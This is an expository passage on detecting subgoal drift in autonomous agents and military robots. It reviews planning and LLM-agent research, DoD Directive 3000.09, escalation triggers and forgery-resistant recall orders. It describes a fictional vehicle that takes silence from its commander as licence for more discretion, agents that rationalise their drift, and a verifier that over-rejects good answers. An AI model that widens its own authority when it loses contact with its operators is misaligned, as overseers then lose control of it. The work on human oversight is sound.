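A planner that watched everything around it would have little time left to plan. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, proposed watching only the facts that had influenced the planner's decisions. Their method has three steps:

1. As the planner builds a plan, it sets a monitor on each fact that affected a choice.
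2. When one of these facts changes, the planner considers whether to respond.
3. If it responds, it adds something to the plan, cuts part of it, or jumps to an option it had passed over.

Suppose a planner wanted to land a helicopter in Washington but chose Pittsburgh because the weather in Washington was bad. It now watches the weather in both cities, since fog in Pittsburgh would ruin the plan and a clear sky in Washington would allow a better one. Dynamic Hierarchical Justification, by comparison, tracks only the facts that a subtask has used.

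In one of their military examples, the goal is to make a river impassable, which requires destroying every crossing that troops could use. If the planner learns of a new crossing, it adds a subgoal to destroy it. If a crossing becomes unusable for some other reason, the planner removes the steps for destroying it, after checking that no other part of the plan needs them. This removes a subgoal that has already been achieved, but it would not help if the army no longer needed to block the river, because no monitor checks the reason for the top-level goal.

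In tests on artificial problems, Veloso and colleagues made a shorter solution available while the planner was still working. With monitors, the planner detected it and finished sooner, though it saved less time when the solution appeared late. In another test, they removed a condition that the planner could not restore. The planner produced correct plans with monitors and unworkable ones without them.

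All these changes happened before anyone carried out the plan, and the program had no general method for the second step, deciding whether a change deserves a response. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* shows why that step is hard with an example. A traffic jam may block a planned route, but if the driver is still several hours away, it may clear in time.

### Watching the reasons for a goal

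Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox (2019), in *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents*, monitored the facts that made a goal worth pursuing. Their agent has to collect wood from seven trees in the video game Minecraft, where hidden archers and arrow traps can injure it on the way.

When the agent's health drops unexpectedly, it works out what could have caused the injury. It then sets a goal for each explanation, such as killing an archer or disarming a trap, and pursues one while watching for evidence about both. If it finds no archer nearby, it drops that goal and turns to the trap. If the archer was never there, the goal was mistaken from the start rather than a case of subgoal drift, but the same monitoring could also let the agent respond when an archer has left.

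The researchers compared this agent with two others, in 50 trials at each of four difficulty levels. One explained its injuries and set new goals but did not monitor those goals, and the other ignored its injuries and kept collecting wood. With no traps, the two agents that explained their injuries did about equally well, because their first guess, an archer, was right. With more traps, the monitoring agent collected more wood. At the highest level, with six traps, the agent that set goals without monitoring them did slightly worse than the one that ignored its injuries, because it wasted time on archers while a trap was hurting it. Letting an agent adopt new goals can therefore be harmful if it has no good way to drop them.

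The Minecraft agent has the reasons for these goals because it set them itself, but the bridge robots would have to get theirs from the brigade's staff.

### Goal-driven autonomy

The Minecraft agent is an example of *goal-driven autonomy*, a design that lets an agent revise its goals while it acts. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, describes its four steps:

1. The agent compares what it observes with what its plan predicted, and looks for a discrepancy.
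2. It finds a possible explanation.
3. It proposes a goal that responds to the explanation.
4. It chooses which of its new and existing goals to pursue next.

Aha's group at the US Naval Research Laboratory tested the design on a small underwater vehicle. Such vehicles may be out of contact for weeks. The vehicle had to survey an area and return. It carried on if it detected only another vessel's engine, but if it also detected sonar pings, it classified the vessel as hostile, retreated to a safe point, and resumed the survey when the pings stopped. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in the water.

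The water was calm, and the other vessel was simulated even in the real trials. The designers had also specified in advance that pings should lead to a retreat. The trials show that a vehicle can suspend a goal and later resume it, but not that it can work out what an unfamiliar situation requires.

The group also built a program for simulated long-range air combat between teams of four aircraft. In 200 battles against an existing program that former fighter pilots had helped design, it won 165 and lost 5. Against a version of itself with simplified components, it won 127 and lost 50. It changed its goals about five times as often as with a simpler detector that recognized only incoming missiles. The victories suggest that the complete system worked well, but they don't show how many of the abandoned goals were still worth pursuing.

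For some discrepancies, the air-combat program first looks for a new plan to reach its current goal, and considers a new goal only if it finds none. This puts local replanning before the intent check, so bridge robots with this design would find the road through the village and never check whether they still needed the ammunition.

### What counts as a surprise

Goal-driven autonomy begins when what an agent observes differs from what it expects, so it depends on which expectations the agent checks. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) compares several kinds. An agent that checks only that its last action worked and its next one is possible may not notice when an opponent turns off a beacon it lit earlier. An agent that compares the whole scene with its prediction will notice the beacon, but it will also react to mud that isn't on its route.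 A compromise is to check only the accumulated results of the agent's own actions. In the experiments the paper reviews, agents that did this did less sensing and still achieved all their goals.

The agent can also check whether the conditions for its larger tasks still hold. In a strategy game, for example, an army unit may still be in a region that its side no longer controls. Every condition for the unit's next action may hold even though a condition for the larger task has failed. Checking the larger task can reveal this before the agent takes more useless actions.

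If the robots at the bridge had expectations only about the fighting, they would detect no discrepancy after the convoy turned away. The enemy would attack as expected, and the robots would still hold the position. To notice the change, they would need an expectation about the larger task, for example that the first trucks will arrive by a certain hour.

### Following the squad

Sometimes an agent can learn that a mission has changed by watching the people around it. Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues (2015), in *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member*, designed an agent to accompany soldiers on surveillance missions. The soldiers may be too busy to give it new instructions, so it has five components for working out what they are doing:

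- A language interpreter turns overheard phrases such as "man down" into facts.
- An explanation generator infers what each soldier has just done.
- A plan recognizer compares these actions with a library of known plans and picks the closest match.
- A goal selector chooses a goal that fits the squad's.
- A plan generator works out how to achieve it.

If a patrolling squad starts to retreat, the agent can infer that the soldiers have met a threat it has not detected, and retreat with them. The plan recognizer is designed to handle missing or mislabelled actions, which matters when the agent sees only part of what happens. Gillespie and colleagues demonstrated the system in a case study rather than a controlled test, so its error rate is unknown.

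This approach works only if the soldiers have noticed the change. A squad heading for a pointless objective looks much like one with a good reason to continue, so the agent would help it continue. The bridge robots have no squad to watch, but if soldiers were guarding the approach road, their departure would be useful evidence that the convoy was not coming.

### Asking whether a failed step matters

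A designer can ask a language model whether a subgoal is important. Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2025) did this with a simulated household robot in *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents*. When a step fails, a language model first judges whether the task needs that step. For example, a robot making coffee should move on if it fails to wash a mug that is already clean. If the step is needed, the model looks for something the robot should have done beforehand, and then for a workaround. If the robot still hasn't succeeded after the last step, the model reviews the whole task.

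With all four stages and GPT-4o as the language model, the robot completed 36.5 per cent of tasks in familiar settings, compared with 24.9 per cent with no recovery method. Without the question about importance, it completed 33.7 per cent. The question also reduced the share of runs that ended because of too many failed actions from 8 to 6 per cent. These gains are modest, but the question is a small addition to the system.

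GPT-4o rated 66 per cent of the failed steps as important, compared with 42 per cent for Llama 3.1 and 25 per cent for Qwen2.5. GPT-4o had written the original plans for all three models, and Farag and colleagues suggest that it may have been biased towards its own work.

The robot asks the question only after a failure, so it would miss a step that succeeds but serves no purpose. At the bridge, the robots would ask it when the farm track closed, and the answer would depend on the task they had recorded. If that task was "hold the bridge", ammunition would matter.

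### A supervisor for language-model agents

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* describes a check that does not need a failure to trigger it. The check is meant for cases where a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. In one example, an agent's first search identifies the actress it needs to answer a question, but the agent then runs three more searches about the same film.

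A second language model, the *steering agent*, reads the question and the record of the work. At each update it makes a quick yes-or-no prediction of whether stepping in could change the outcome. It reasons at length and writes guidance only if "yes" seems likely enough. To train it, the researchers picked moments in earlier runs and continued from each one several times, with different interventions and with none. They then rewarded interventions that led to better final answers.

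A supervisor model trained to steer a single search agent raised the agent's average score on seven sets of questions by 6.66 points, from 42.70 to 49.36 out of 100. It intervened slightly less than once per task, and the agent took slightly fewer turns. An untrained supervisor added only 1.84 points. The supervisor also helped less when the researchers trained it instead to plan the work in advance or to check the finished answer, so the timing of its help seems to matter.

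The results were more mixed for a team of five agents with different roles. Here the supervisor could add a note or send work back when one agent handed over to another.

| Supervision of the team | Average score | Interventions per task | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.49 | – | 9.2 |
| Untrained, about a quarter of turns | 41.44 | 3.37 | 13.5 |
| Trained, about a quarter of turns | 46.39 | 2.67 | 10.4 |
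| Untrained, every handover | 35.34 | 10.19 | 24.1 |
| Trained, every handover | 47.83 | 6.00 | 11.9 |

The untrained supervisor lowered the score, and lowered it further when it intervened more often. Adding a supervisor therefore does not guarantee improvement, and a designer should test the team with and without one.

The question stayed the same throughout each task, and the researchers had correct answers to train the steering agent on. The agent learned to notice wasted effort towards a goal that was still worth achieving, but this doesn't show whether it would also notice that nobody needed the answer any more.

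### Recording purposes and measuring change

A supervisor can compare an action with its purpose only if a record of the purpose survives. In *Use and Disuse*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep this record in a stack of *intents*, with the broadest at the bottom and the most immediate at the top. Each intent contains a purpose, the conditions for ending it, and the point in the conversation where it began. There is no separate field for the reason behind an intent, but the broader intent below it can serve as the reason. In the bridge example, the stack might be, from bottom to top, "protect the villages", "get the convoy across", "hold the bridge" and "fetch ammunition".

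Before each step, a separate language model decides whether to keep the stack of intents as it is, add a more specific intent, close one that has ended, or close one and open another. When an intent closes, the system replaces that intent's messages with a summary of the information needed for the remaining work.

The system scored 88.7 per cent in a test that mixed several tasks. When Zeng and colleagues had it write summaries without considering the intents, the score fell to 65.6 per cent and the summaries kept far more irrelevant material. Both versions still used the stack to guide the agent, so this comparison shows that recording purposes improves memory, but not that the system drops them at the right time. The conditions for ending an intent cover only success and failure, so a designer would have to add one for when "hold the bridge" is going well but no longer helps the convoy.

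*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses a *staleness score* that needs no record of purpose. The agent rescues valuable objects from simulated fires, floods and high winds. A language model gives it a list of objects to fetch, and the score measures how much has changed since then. The score is a weighted sum of the time that has passed, how far the agent has moved, changes in the objects (with more weight for valuable ones), and changes in the hazard. When it reaches 0.6, the agent discards the list and asks for a new one.

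A second language model checks in the background whether the current action is still appropriate. The complete system saved 44 per cent of the objects' value on average, compared with 25 per cent for the best ordinary language-model agent. Some of this gain may have come from training, since training alone raised that agent's result to 35 per cent. Without the background check, the system saved 40 per cent. Zheng and colleagues did not test the system with only the staleness score removed, so the score's own contribution is unknown.

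The score is a poor intent check because it measures how much has changed, not whether the change is relevant. Heavy shelling around the bridge could raise the score even while the convoy was still on its way. The score would not rise at all when the convoy was diverted, because the robots could not see it happen. Even a high score would only make the robots replan, not review the goal.

### A check for the bridge

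One check could combine the useful parts of these designs. The staff would store each reason for the order as a separate entry and link it to something the robots can observe. Suppose the fight at the bridge also keeps enemy troops away from the ford.

| Stored with "hold the bridge" | What the robots observe | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The convoy will cross here | Mines on the approach road, and no trucks by the expected hour | The convoy has probably gone elsewhere, so this reason no longer supports staying |
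| The fight keeps enemy troops away from the ford | Whether enemy vehicles stay near the bridge or head upstream | If the enemy has left for the ford, this reason has failed too |
| The operation must protect the villages | Houses beside the proposed supply road | The robots reject that road, whatever the state of the other entries |

The robots should withdraw and cancel the supply runs when they are sure enough that neither of the first two reasons still holds. If only the convoy has gone, they should stay, but their task has changed. They no longer have to keep the roadway clear for trucks, so they could block the bridge or fire from further back.

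The third entry limits the means the robots may use, so it applies even if the convoy is an hour away and they badly need ammunition.

The robots should run this check before every repair to the plan, as well as at intervals. Otherwise they could choose a new route before checking the goal, as the air-combat program does. When shellfire closes the farm track, they should first calculate whether the fight still has a purpose, and search for another road only if it does.

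### Reasons that a machine can evaluate

The check is harder than it looks in the table. "Protect the villages" has to become something the software can measure, such as a minimum distance between the supply road and the nearest house. The air-combat program similarly turns broad aims, such as keeping its aircraft safe, into scores between 0 and 1. But any measure like this can miss part of what the commander meant. For example, a road 300 metres from the village might pass the test and still draw drones towards the village.

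A language model given the purpose in the commander's own words might detect that danger. However, the disagreement over which household steps mattered suggests that different models could reach different decisions from the same sentence. The designer has to choose between a predictable but incomplete measure and a broader judgement that is harder to predict.

### Missing and false evidence

Most of these monitors respond when a fact changes, so they do nothing when no information arrives. The expected arrival time in the table helps because it lets the robots treat the absence of trucks as an observation. The robots could also look for evidence instead of waiting for it, for example by sending a small drone along the approach road. The Minecraft agent does this on a small scale, since it can see a trap only after turning towards it and using a sensing action.

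An enemy can also exploit an intent check. The underwater vehicle stops its survey whenever it detects hostile sonar, so an enemy who discovered this rule could keep it away with a sonar transmitter. At the bridge, the enemy could lay a few mines on the approach road to make the robots infer that the convoy had turned back. The designer should therefore give less weight to signs that are easy to fake and require at least one that is hard to fake, such as a sighting of the convoy on another road.

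### Who judges the check

An agent that has drifted may misjudge whether it has drifted. In the trading experiments described earlier, one model named the holdings it should sell and then found a reason to keep them. Asking such an agent whether it is still serving its purpose may only lead it to justify its current course more convincingly.

A separate judge avoids some of this problem, but its own subgoal can come to dominate the task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a verifier in a team of agents. Its job was to let only good answers through, but it repeatedly rejected answers that already met the goal. A judge that reads the agent's full history might also pick up the agent's drift, as some of the newer trading agents did when they took over from a weaker one. Giving the judge only the stored reasons and the current observations may be safer,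 though the experiments described here do not test this.

### The price of checking

Most simulators pause while a language model chooses its next action. Zheng and colleagues let the fires and floods continue, and performance fell sharply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet saved 77 per cent of the value in fires when the simulation paused, but only 10 per cent when it did not. It took about 13 seconds per decision. GPT-5 took about 4 seconds, but decisions still used two-thirds of its running time, and in one example it lost time by repeatedly changing its target. A faster model would lose less, but even a short pause may be too long under fire. Running the check in the background while the robots keep fighting avoids the pause.

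Frequent checks also create more chances to leave by mistake. Suppose the convoy is still coming, and at each check the robots have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it isn't. If they check once an hour for six hours, they have about a 6 per cent chance of leaving wrongly. Checking every ten minutes raises that to about 30 per cent. The earlier calculation of the best interval did not include this risk.

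Requiring two such conclusions in a row would reduce the risk at ten-minute intervals to about 0.3 per cent and delay a justified withdrawal by only ten minutes. But this works only if the errors are independent. If a false report of the convoy's diversion caused the first error, the second check will probably repeat it.

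## Escalation triggers: when the agent must stop or ask

An intent check leaves the final judgement to the agent, which may be mistaken or deceived. An *escalation trigger* is a condition, set in advance, under which the agent must stop or return the decision to a human or a higher-level agent, so less depends on the agent's own judgement. Armies have long set such conditions for people, and US policy requires a simple form of them in autonomous weapons.

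### Rules for subordinates

The German tradition of mission-type orders, *Auftragstaktik*, is famous for the freedom it gave officers. Under *Truppenführung*, the German army's 1933 field manual, a leader could change or abandon a mission that events had overtaken, but then had to report the decision and take responsibility for the consequences.

Robots can report but cannot take responsibility, so if they wrongly abandon the bridge, someone has to answer for the rule that let them leave. Drawing on earlier work, Hepworth and colleagues conclude that machines can handle accepting risk but cannot share in the mutual trust that mission command depends on. They think machines can follow a commander's intent in some contexts but not others.

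US Army doctrine also lets subordinates depart from an order, but they should contact the commander first if time permits. The Army's planning manual, *The Operations Process* (2019), adds *decision points*, the times or places where the commander expects to face a key decision. The staff work out beforehand what the commander will need to know by then. In the bridge example, they might plan for the commander to choose between the bridge and the ford at noon, once scouts have checked both roads.

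The manual distinguishes decisions anticipated in the order from unanticipated adjustments. The same distinction would suit a machine. The robots can carry out a response that the staff have already written, such as leaving when they see the convoy on the other road, but they should refer anything else to a human if they can reach one.

Army leaders also explain an order back to their commander, first saying what they understand the intent and their tasks to be, and later how they plan to carry them out. This can expose disagreements like the one Shattuck and Woods found over the word "delay". In Hepworth and colleagues' story of the robot vehicle and the wounded soldier, the vehicle likewise confirms its mission, route and main constraints before it sets off.

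A machine could repeat an order perfectly without connecting it to anything it can observe. A better test would be to ask the bridge robots what they would do if the convoy turned towards the ford, the farm track closed, or the radio failed, and to compare their answers with the commander's. Shattuck tested company commanders in much the same way. The staff could test software on hundreds of such cases overnight.

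### A time limit and an area

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, as well as less independent ones. All of these weapons should complete each engagement "within a timeframe and geographic area", and within other relevant constraints, that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

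Three senior officials must verify that a new autonomous weapon meets this standard before formal development begins, unless it belongs to an exempt class, such as supervised systems that defend a base against missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can waive their review when there is an urgent military need. The weapon must still meet the standard, but without the review there is less to ensure that it does.

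On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the dangers of a rapid revision, and asked how the department would reduce the risks if it fielded weapons faster, shortened their testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) had reported that a January memo "apparently" removed the directive's requirement for human judgement. But Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still treated the requirement as current on 24 July, with the update pending. The deadline passed in early September and no replacement appears to be public, so the 2023 wording is probably still in force. According to NOTUS's *The U.S.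 Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Senate defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law.

Limits on time and area would restrict subgoal drift without detecting it. If the staff gave the bridge robots 12 hours and a two-kilometre radius, the robots could keep fighting for six hours after the convoy turned away without exceeding either limit. The staff could add "only while the convoy is due to cross here" as an operational constraint, but the directive doesn't require them to.

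Two of the directive's definitions leave further gaps. An *unintended engagement* is the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, including excessive harm to others. The robots were meant to fight the enemy troops at the bridge, so fighting them would not count as unintended, even if the battle no longer served its purpose. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it would probably not cover the supply vehicles that drove through the village.

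Just Security describes a related problem with targets. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The drones are still within their limits on time and area, but the formation the commander approved attacking no longer exists, so it is unclear whether they may hunt for single tanks in the same area. A trigger for this case would have to compare what the drones find with what the commander approved.

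### Decisions made beforehand

Some machine decisions happen too fast for a human to follow, and others happen so rarely that nobody can stay alert for them. In the chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, Kate Devitt (2023) proposes that people make these decisions earlier, in an *advance control directive*. The idea is modeled on medical directives, in which patients can record what treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide.

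Commanders would first work with the machine in simulations, exercises and trials. A simulator could slow down a split-second defence against missiles, or compress weeks of an underwater patrol, so people could examine each choice at a human pace. The commanders would then consult experts and, without the pressure of battle, specify which future actions they authorize. If something went wrong, investigators could compare what the machine did with what the commanders had authorized.

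This would make a human responsible for the bridge robots' withdrawal, as the German rule requires. Devitt does not specify what a directive for any particular weapon should permit, and leaves its legal form to later work. Commanders may not foresee the battle, just as people who write down their treatment wishes may not foresee their illness. An advance directive can remain in force after its assumptions stop being true, so it should include its reasons and an expiry date.

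Hepworth and colleagues use "meaningful human command" differently, for a relationship in which the machine receives its limits as part of an ordinary order. Their fictional vehicle offers the commander three routes to the hospital: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one, and a well-hidden one that is steep and slow. The commander picks the partly covered route and puts concealment ahead of speed. The order limits detours to 5 per cent and requires the vehicle to report if its risk of detection rises above normal limits.

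The trail is dusty, so the vehicle slows down to stay hidden. This adds only 2 to 3 per cent to the journey time, so the vehicle informs the commander and carries on. The later detour round the fallen tree adds 7 per cent, bringing the total delay to 9 or 10 per cent. A delay limit should apply to the running total, because otherwise three detours of 4 per cent each would lengthen the journey by 12 per cent without setting off a 5 per cent trigger.

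The order also lacks an instruction for when the vehicle's message reaches nobody. When that happens, the vehicle treats the silence as permission to use more of its own judgement, and Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that had exceeded its limits and could not get an operator's input would have to end the engagement.

Each default suits its own case. The detour used no force, and stopping in the forest might have killed the soldier. But if an armed robot gained authority whenever its link failed, an enemy could loosen the robot's limits by jamming the link. One compromise would be to give a robot that loses contact more authority to slow down, cease fire or withdraw, but no more authority to choose new kinds of target or accept more danger to civilians.

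### What can set off a trigger

| Trigger | Example at the bridge | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | The order lapses at 6 p.m. | The convoy turns away at noon |
| Distance | The robots ask before going more than a kilometre from the bridge | A pointless fight that stays in one place |
| Resource use | They ask when half the ammunition has gone | A pointless occupation with little shooting |
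| Number of repairs | They ask before changing the supply route a second time | A first change that leads through the village |
| Failed assumption | They ask when they learn of mines on the approach road | A diversion that leaves no sign near the bridge |
| Loss of contact | They switch to a prearranged plan after an hour of silence | A lapse that nobody mentions while the radio works |

Time, ammunition and the number of repairs are easy for a robot to measure and hard for an enemy to falsify. Distance is slightly harder to measure reliably, since an enemy can interfere with satellite navigation. All four are only loosely related to the purpose of the task. Heavy use of ammunition may mean the robots are stuck in a useless fight, or that the enemy badly wants the bridge because the convoy is about to cross it.

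A failed assumption is the most informative trigger but the least dependable, because the robots may never see the evidence. A designer can use cruder measures, such as a time limit, as a backstop. If the robots miss every sign that the convoy has gone, they will still reach the time limit at 6 p.m.

The mechanisms for several of these triggers are already common. Many civilian drones stop at a boundary drawn on a map and fly home when they lose their signal. Devitt describes the Ocius Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that operates by itself at sea but comes under remote control when it needs human oversight, for instance to avoid a collision. In the ship and tennis simulations described earlier, agents did well when control returned to the higher level at the end of each timed subgoal. In all six in-water trials, the US Naval Research Laboratory's underwater vehicle broke off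 its survey when it received signs of a hostile vessel.

This evidence shows that machines can obey a trigger, but not how often a trigger goes off when an order has lost its purpose or how often it interrupts a sound mission. The case for counting repairs is weaker because it rests on Tewari's mathematical model of repairs that make a plan harder to change. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of a weapon's limits on time and area, but that requirement alone is not evidence that the limits work.

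### Calls to a busy operator

A call to the operator is useful only if the answer could change what the robots do. Similarly, measuring the damage to a plan is useful only if the result could change the response. Even when calls are useful, answering one leaves the operator with less attention for the others.

The following numbers are illustrative. An operator supervises 40 missions a day, and in four of them the subgoal loses its purpose. A lapse that the operator doesn't hear about loses 30 units of value, and a needless call loses 1. The designer can choose between three settings for the trigger:

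- A sensitive trigger calls the operator in 90 per cent of the lapsed missions and 50 per cent of the sound ones.
- A moderate trigger calls in 75 per cent of the lapsed missions and 25 per cent of the sound ones.
- A strict trigger calls in 50 per cent of the lapsed missions and 5 per cent of the sound ones.

| Trigger | Calls about real lapses | Needless calls | Loss if the operator answers every call | Loss if the operator can answer only 12 |
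|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 3.6 | 18 | 30 | 70 |
| Moderate | 3 | 9 | 39 | 39 |
| Strict | 2 | 1.8 | 61.8 | 61.8 |

If the operator could answer every call, the most sensitive trigger would be best, because missing a lapse is much worse than taking a needless call. But it produces 21.6 calls a day. If the operator can answer only 12 of them and can't tell which matter, those 12 will include two real lapses on average. The other two lapses go unnoticed, for a loss of 2 × 30 + 10 = 70, the highest of the three triggers.

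A designer could recover some of this loss by having the robots report the estimated probability of a lapse, so that the operator can answer the most urgent calls first. Adding a second operator would also help. Lowering the threshold without either change would make the system look more careful but catch fewer lapses than the moderate setting.

The example assumes that robots carry on if nobody answers. If they withdrew instead, they would stop for every lapse the sensitive trigger detected, but they would also abandon eight sound missions a day. In the original bridge example, abandoning a sound mission was nine times as harmful as a needless fight. At that ratio, the eight withdrawals would lose 8 × 270 = 2,160 units. How robots respond to an unanswered call can matter far more than how sensitive the trigger is.

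### When nobody can answer

Robots that lose contact at the bridge can continue, hold, withdraw or end the mission, and each could be the wrong choice.

If they continue, they keep fighting and resupplying as before, perhaps for nothing. If they hold, they stay at the bridge but fire only when attacked, stop sending vehicles along new roads and do not pursue anyone. This reduces the danger to the village, but their ammunition will run down, and a capable enemy may notice that they have become passive.

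If the robots withdraw, the enemy may hold the bridge by the time the convoy arrives. The robots could also come under fire on the farm track or run into friendly troops who are not expecting them. If they instead end the mission by locking their weapons and shutting down, they will do no more harm, but they will abandon the bridge at once and the enemy will be able to capture them.

A timetable is better than a single default because the evidence changes as the silence continues. Suppose the robots start with a 20 per cent chance that the convoy has gone elsewhere. If it is merely late, it has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each hour after it was due. Every hour without trucks doubles the odds of a diversion, so its probability reaches 50 per cent after two hours, 80 per cent after four and 94 per cent after six. The robots should therefore leave after six hours under the 90 per cent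 threshold calculated earlier. If they can get supplies only through the village, the threshold is 75 per cent and they should leave after four hours.

Those thresholds leave out the danger of withdrawing. If withdrawing under fire would do half as much harm as a needless fight, the 90 per cent threshold rises to 95 per cent and the robots should wait a seventh hour. If it would do as much harm as a needless fight, they should not withdraw on this evidence, however long they wait. Holding then becomes more attractive than continuing or withdrawing, because it reduces the harm from a needless fight without exposing the robots on the road.

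A reasonable timetable might have the robots continue until the convoy is two hours late, hold after that, and withdraw after six hours if the farm track is open. They should move to the next step early if they see the convoy on another road, and return to full defence if the trucks appear.

The staff would know the timetable too. They could not speak to the robots, but at eight o'clock they could work out whether the bridge still had defenders and warn the convoy if it did not. A robot that used its own discretion, even good discretion, would not give them this advantage, because nobody at headquarters could predict what it would decide. However, an enemy who captured the timetable, or guessed it from watching other robots, could wait for the withdrawal.

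None of the published trials described here, including DARPA's tests of drones without communications, put armed robots to this choice.

### A recall the enemy cannot forge

Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate a weapon's functions, and protection against interference by unauthorized people. These aims conflict because making a weapon easier for operators to deactivate may also make it easier for an enemy to deactivate.

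A *digital signature* solves part of the problem. Headquarters signs each order with a secret key. The robots carry a matching public key, which can check signatures but not produce them, so an enemy who captures a robot cannot use its key to forge a recall. Each order should also name the group it is meant for and carry a serial number and an expiry time. Otherwise the enemy could record a genuine recall and play it back a week later.

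Signatures are routine in banking and software updates, where messages usually get through. At the bridge, signatures would let the robots reject a forged order, but the real one would still not reach them. A short code that can travel by other means would help. Before the mission, the staff choose a long random number, scramble it with a calculation that is practically impossible to reverse, and load the result into the robots. To recall the robots, the staff reveal the original number. The robots scramble it the same way and check that the results match.

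The staff could send the number by loudspeaker, by a drone that flashes a light, on a printed sheet that a robot's camera can read, or with a scout on foot. An enemy who intercepted the number could use it only to trigger the recall, but might wait to do so until the staff needed the bridge again. Each number should therefore work for only a few hours, which requires clocks that the enemy cannot alter.

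The alternative to a recall order is to make permission to fight expire unless headquarters renews it. The robots would receive a signed renewal every few hours and begin to withdraw if one failed to arrive. This works like the expiry date on the order to hold the bridge, with a signature to prevent forgery. The drawback is that jamming would make the robots withdraw even if the fight were still necessary, whereas under a recall system it would keep them fighting after the fight had become pointless.

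Which system is safer depends on the mission. Renewals are safer for armed robots near a village, where an unwanted fight could kill civilians, while recalls are safer for robots defending a position that others need to survive. Longer intervals between renewals make jamming less effective but also let a pointless fight last longer.

The designer also has to decide who may issue the recall. If the only officer with the secret number dies, the robots could wait, like Onoda, for an order from a command that no longer exists, so a higher headquarters should have a copy. The robots also need separate codes for ceasing fire, withdrawing and covering someone else's withdrawal, rather than a single code for "stop". The order to break off the *Mayaguez* operation almost deprived the Marines of the reinforcements they needed to get away.
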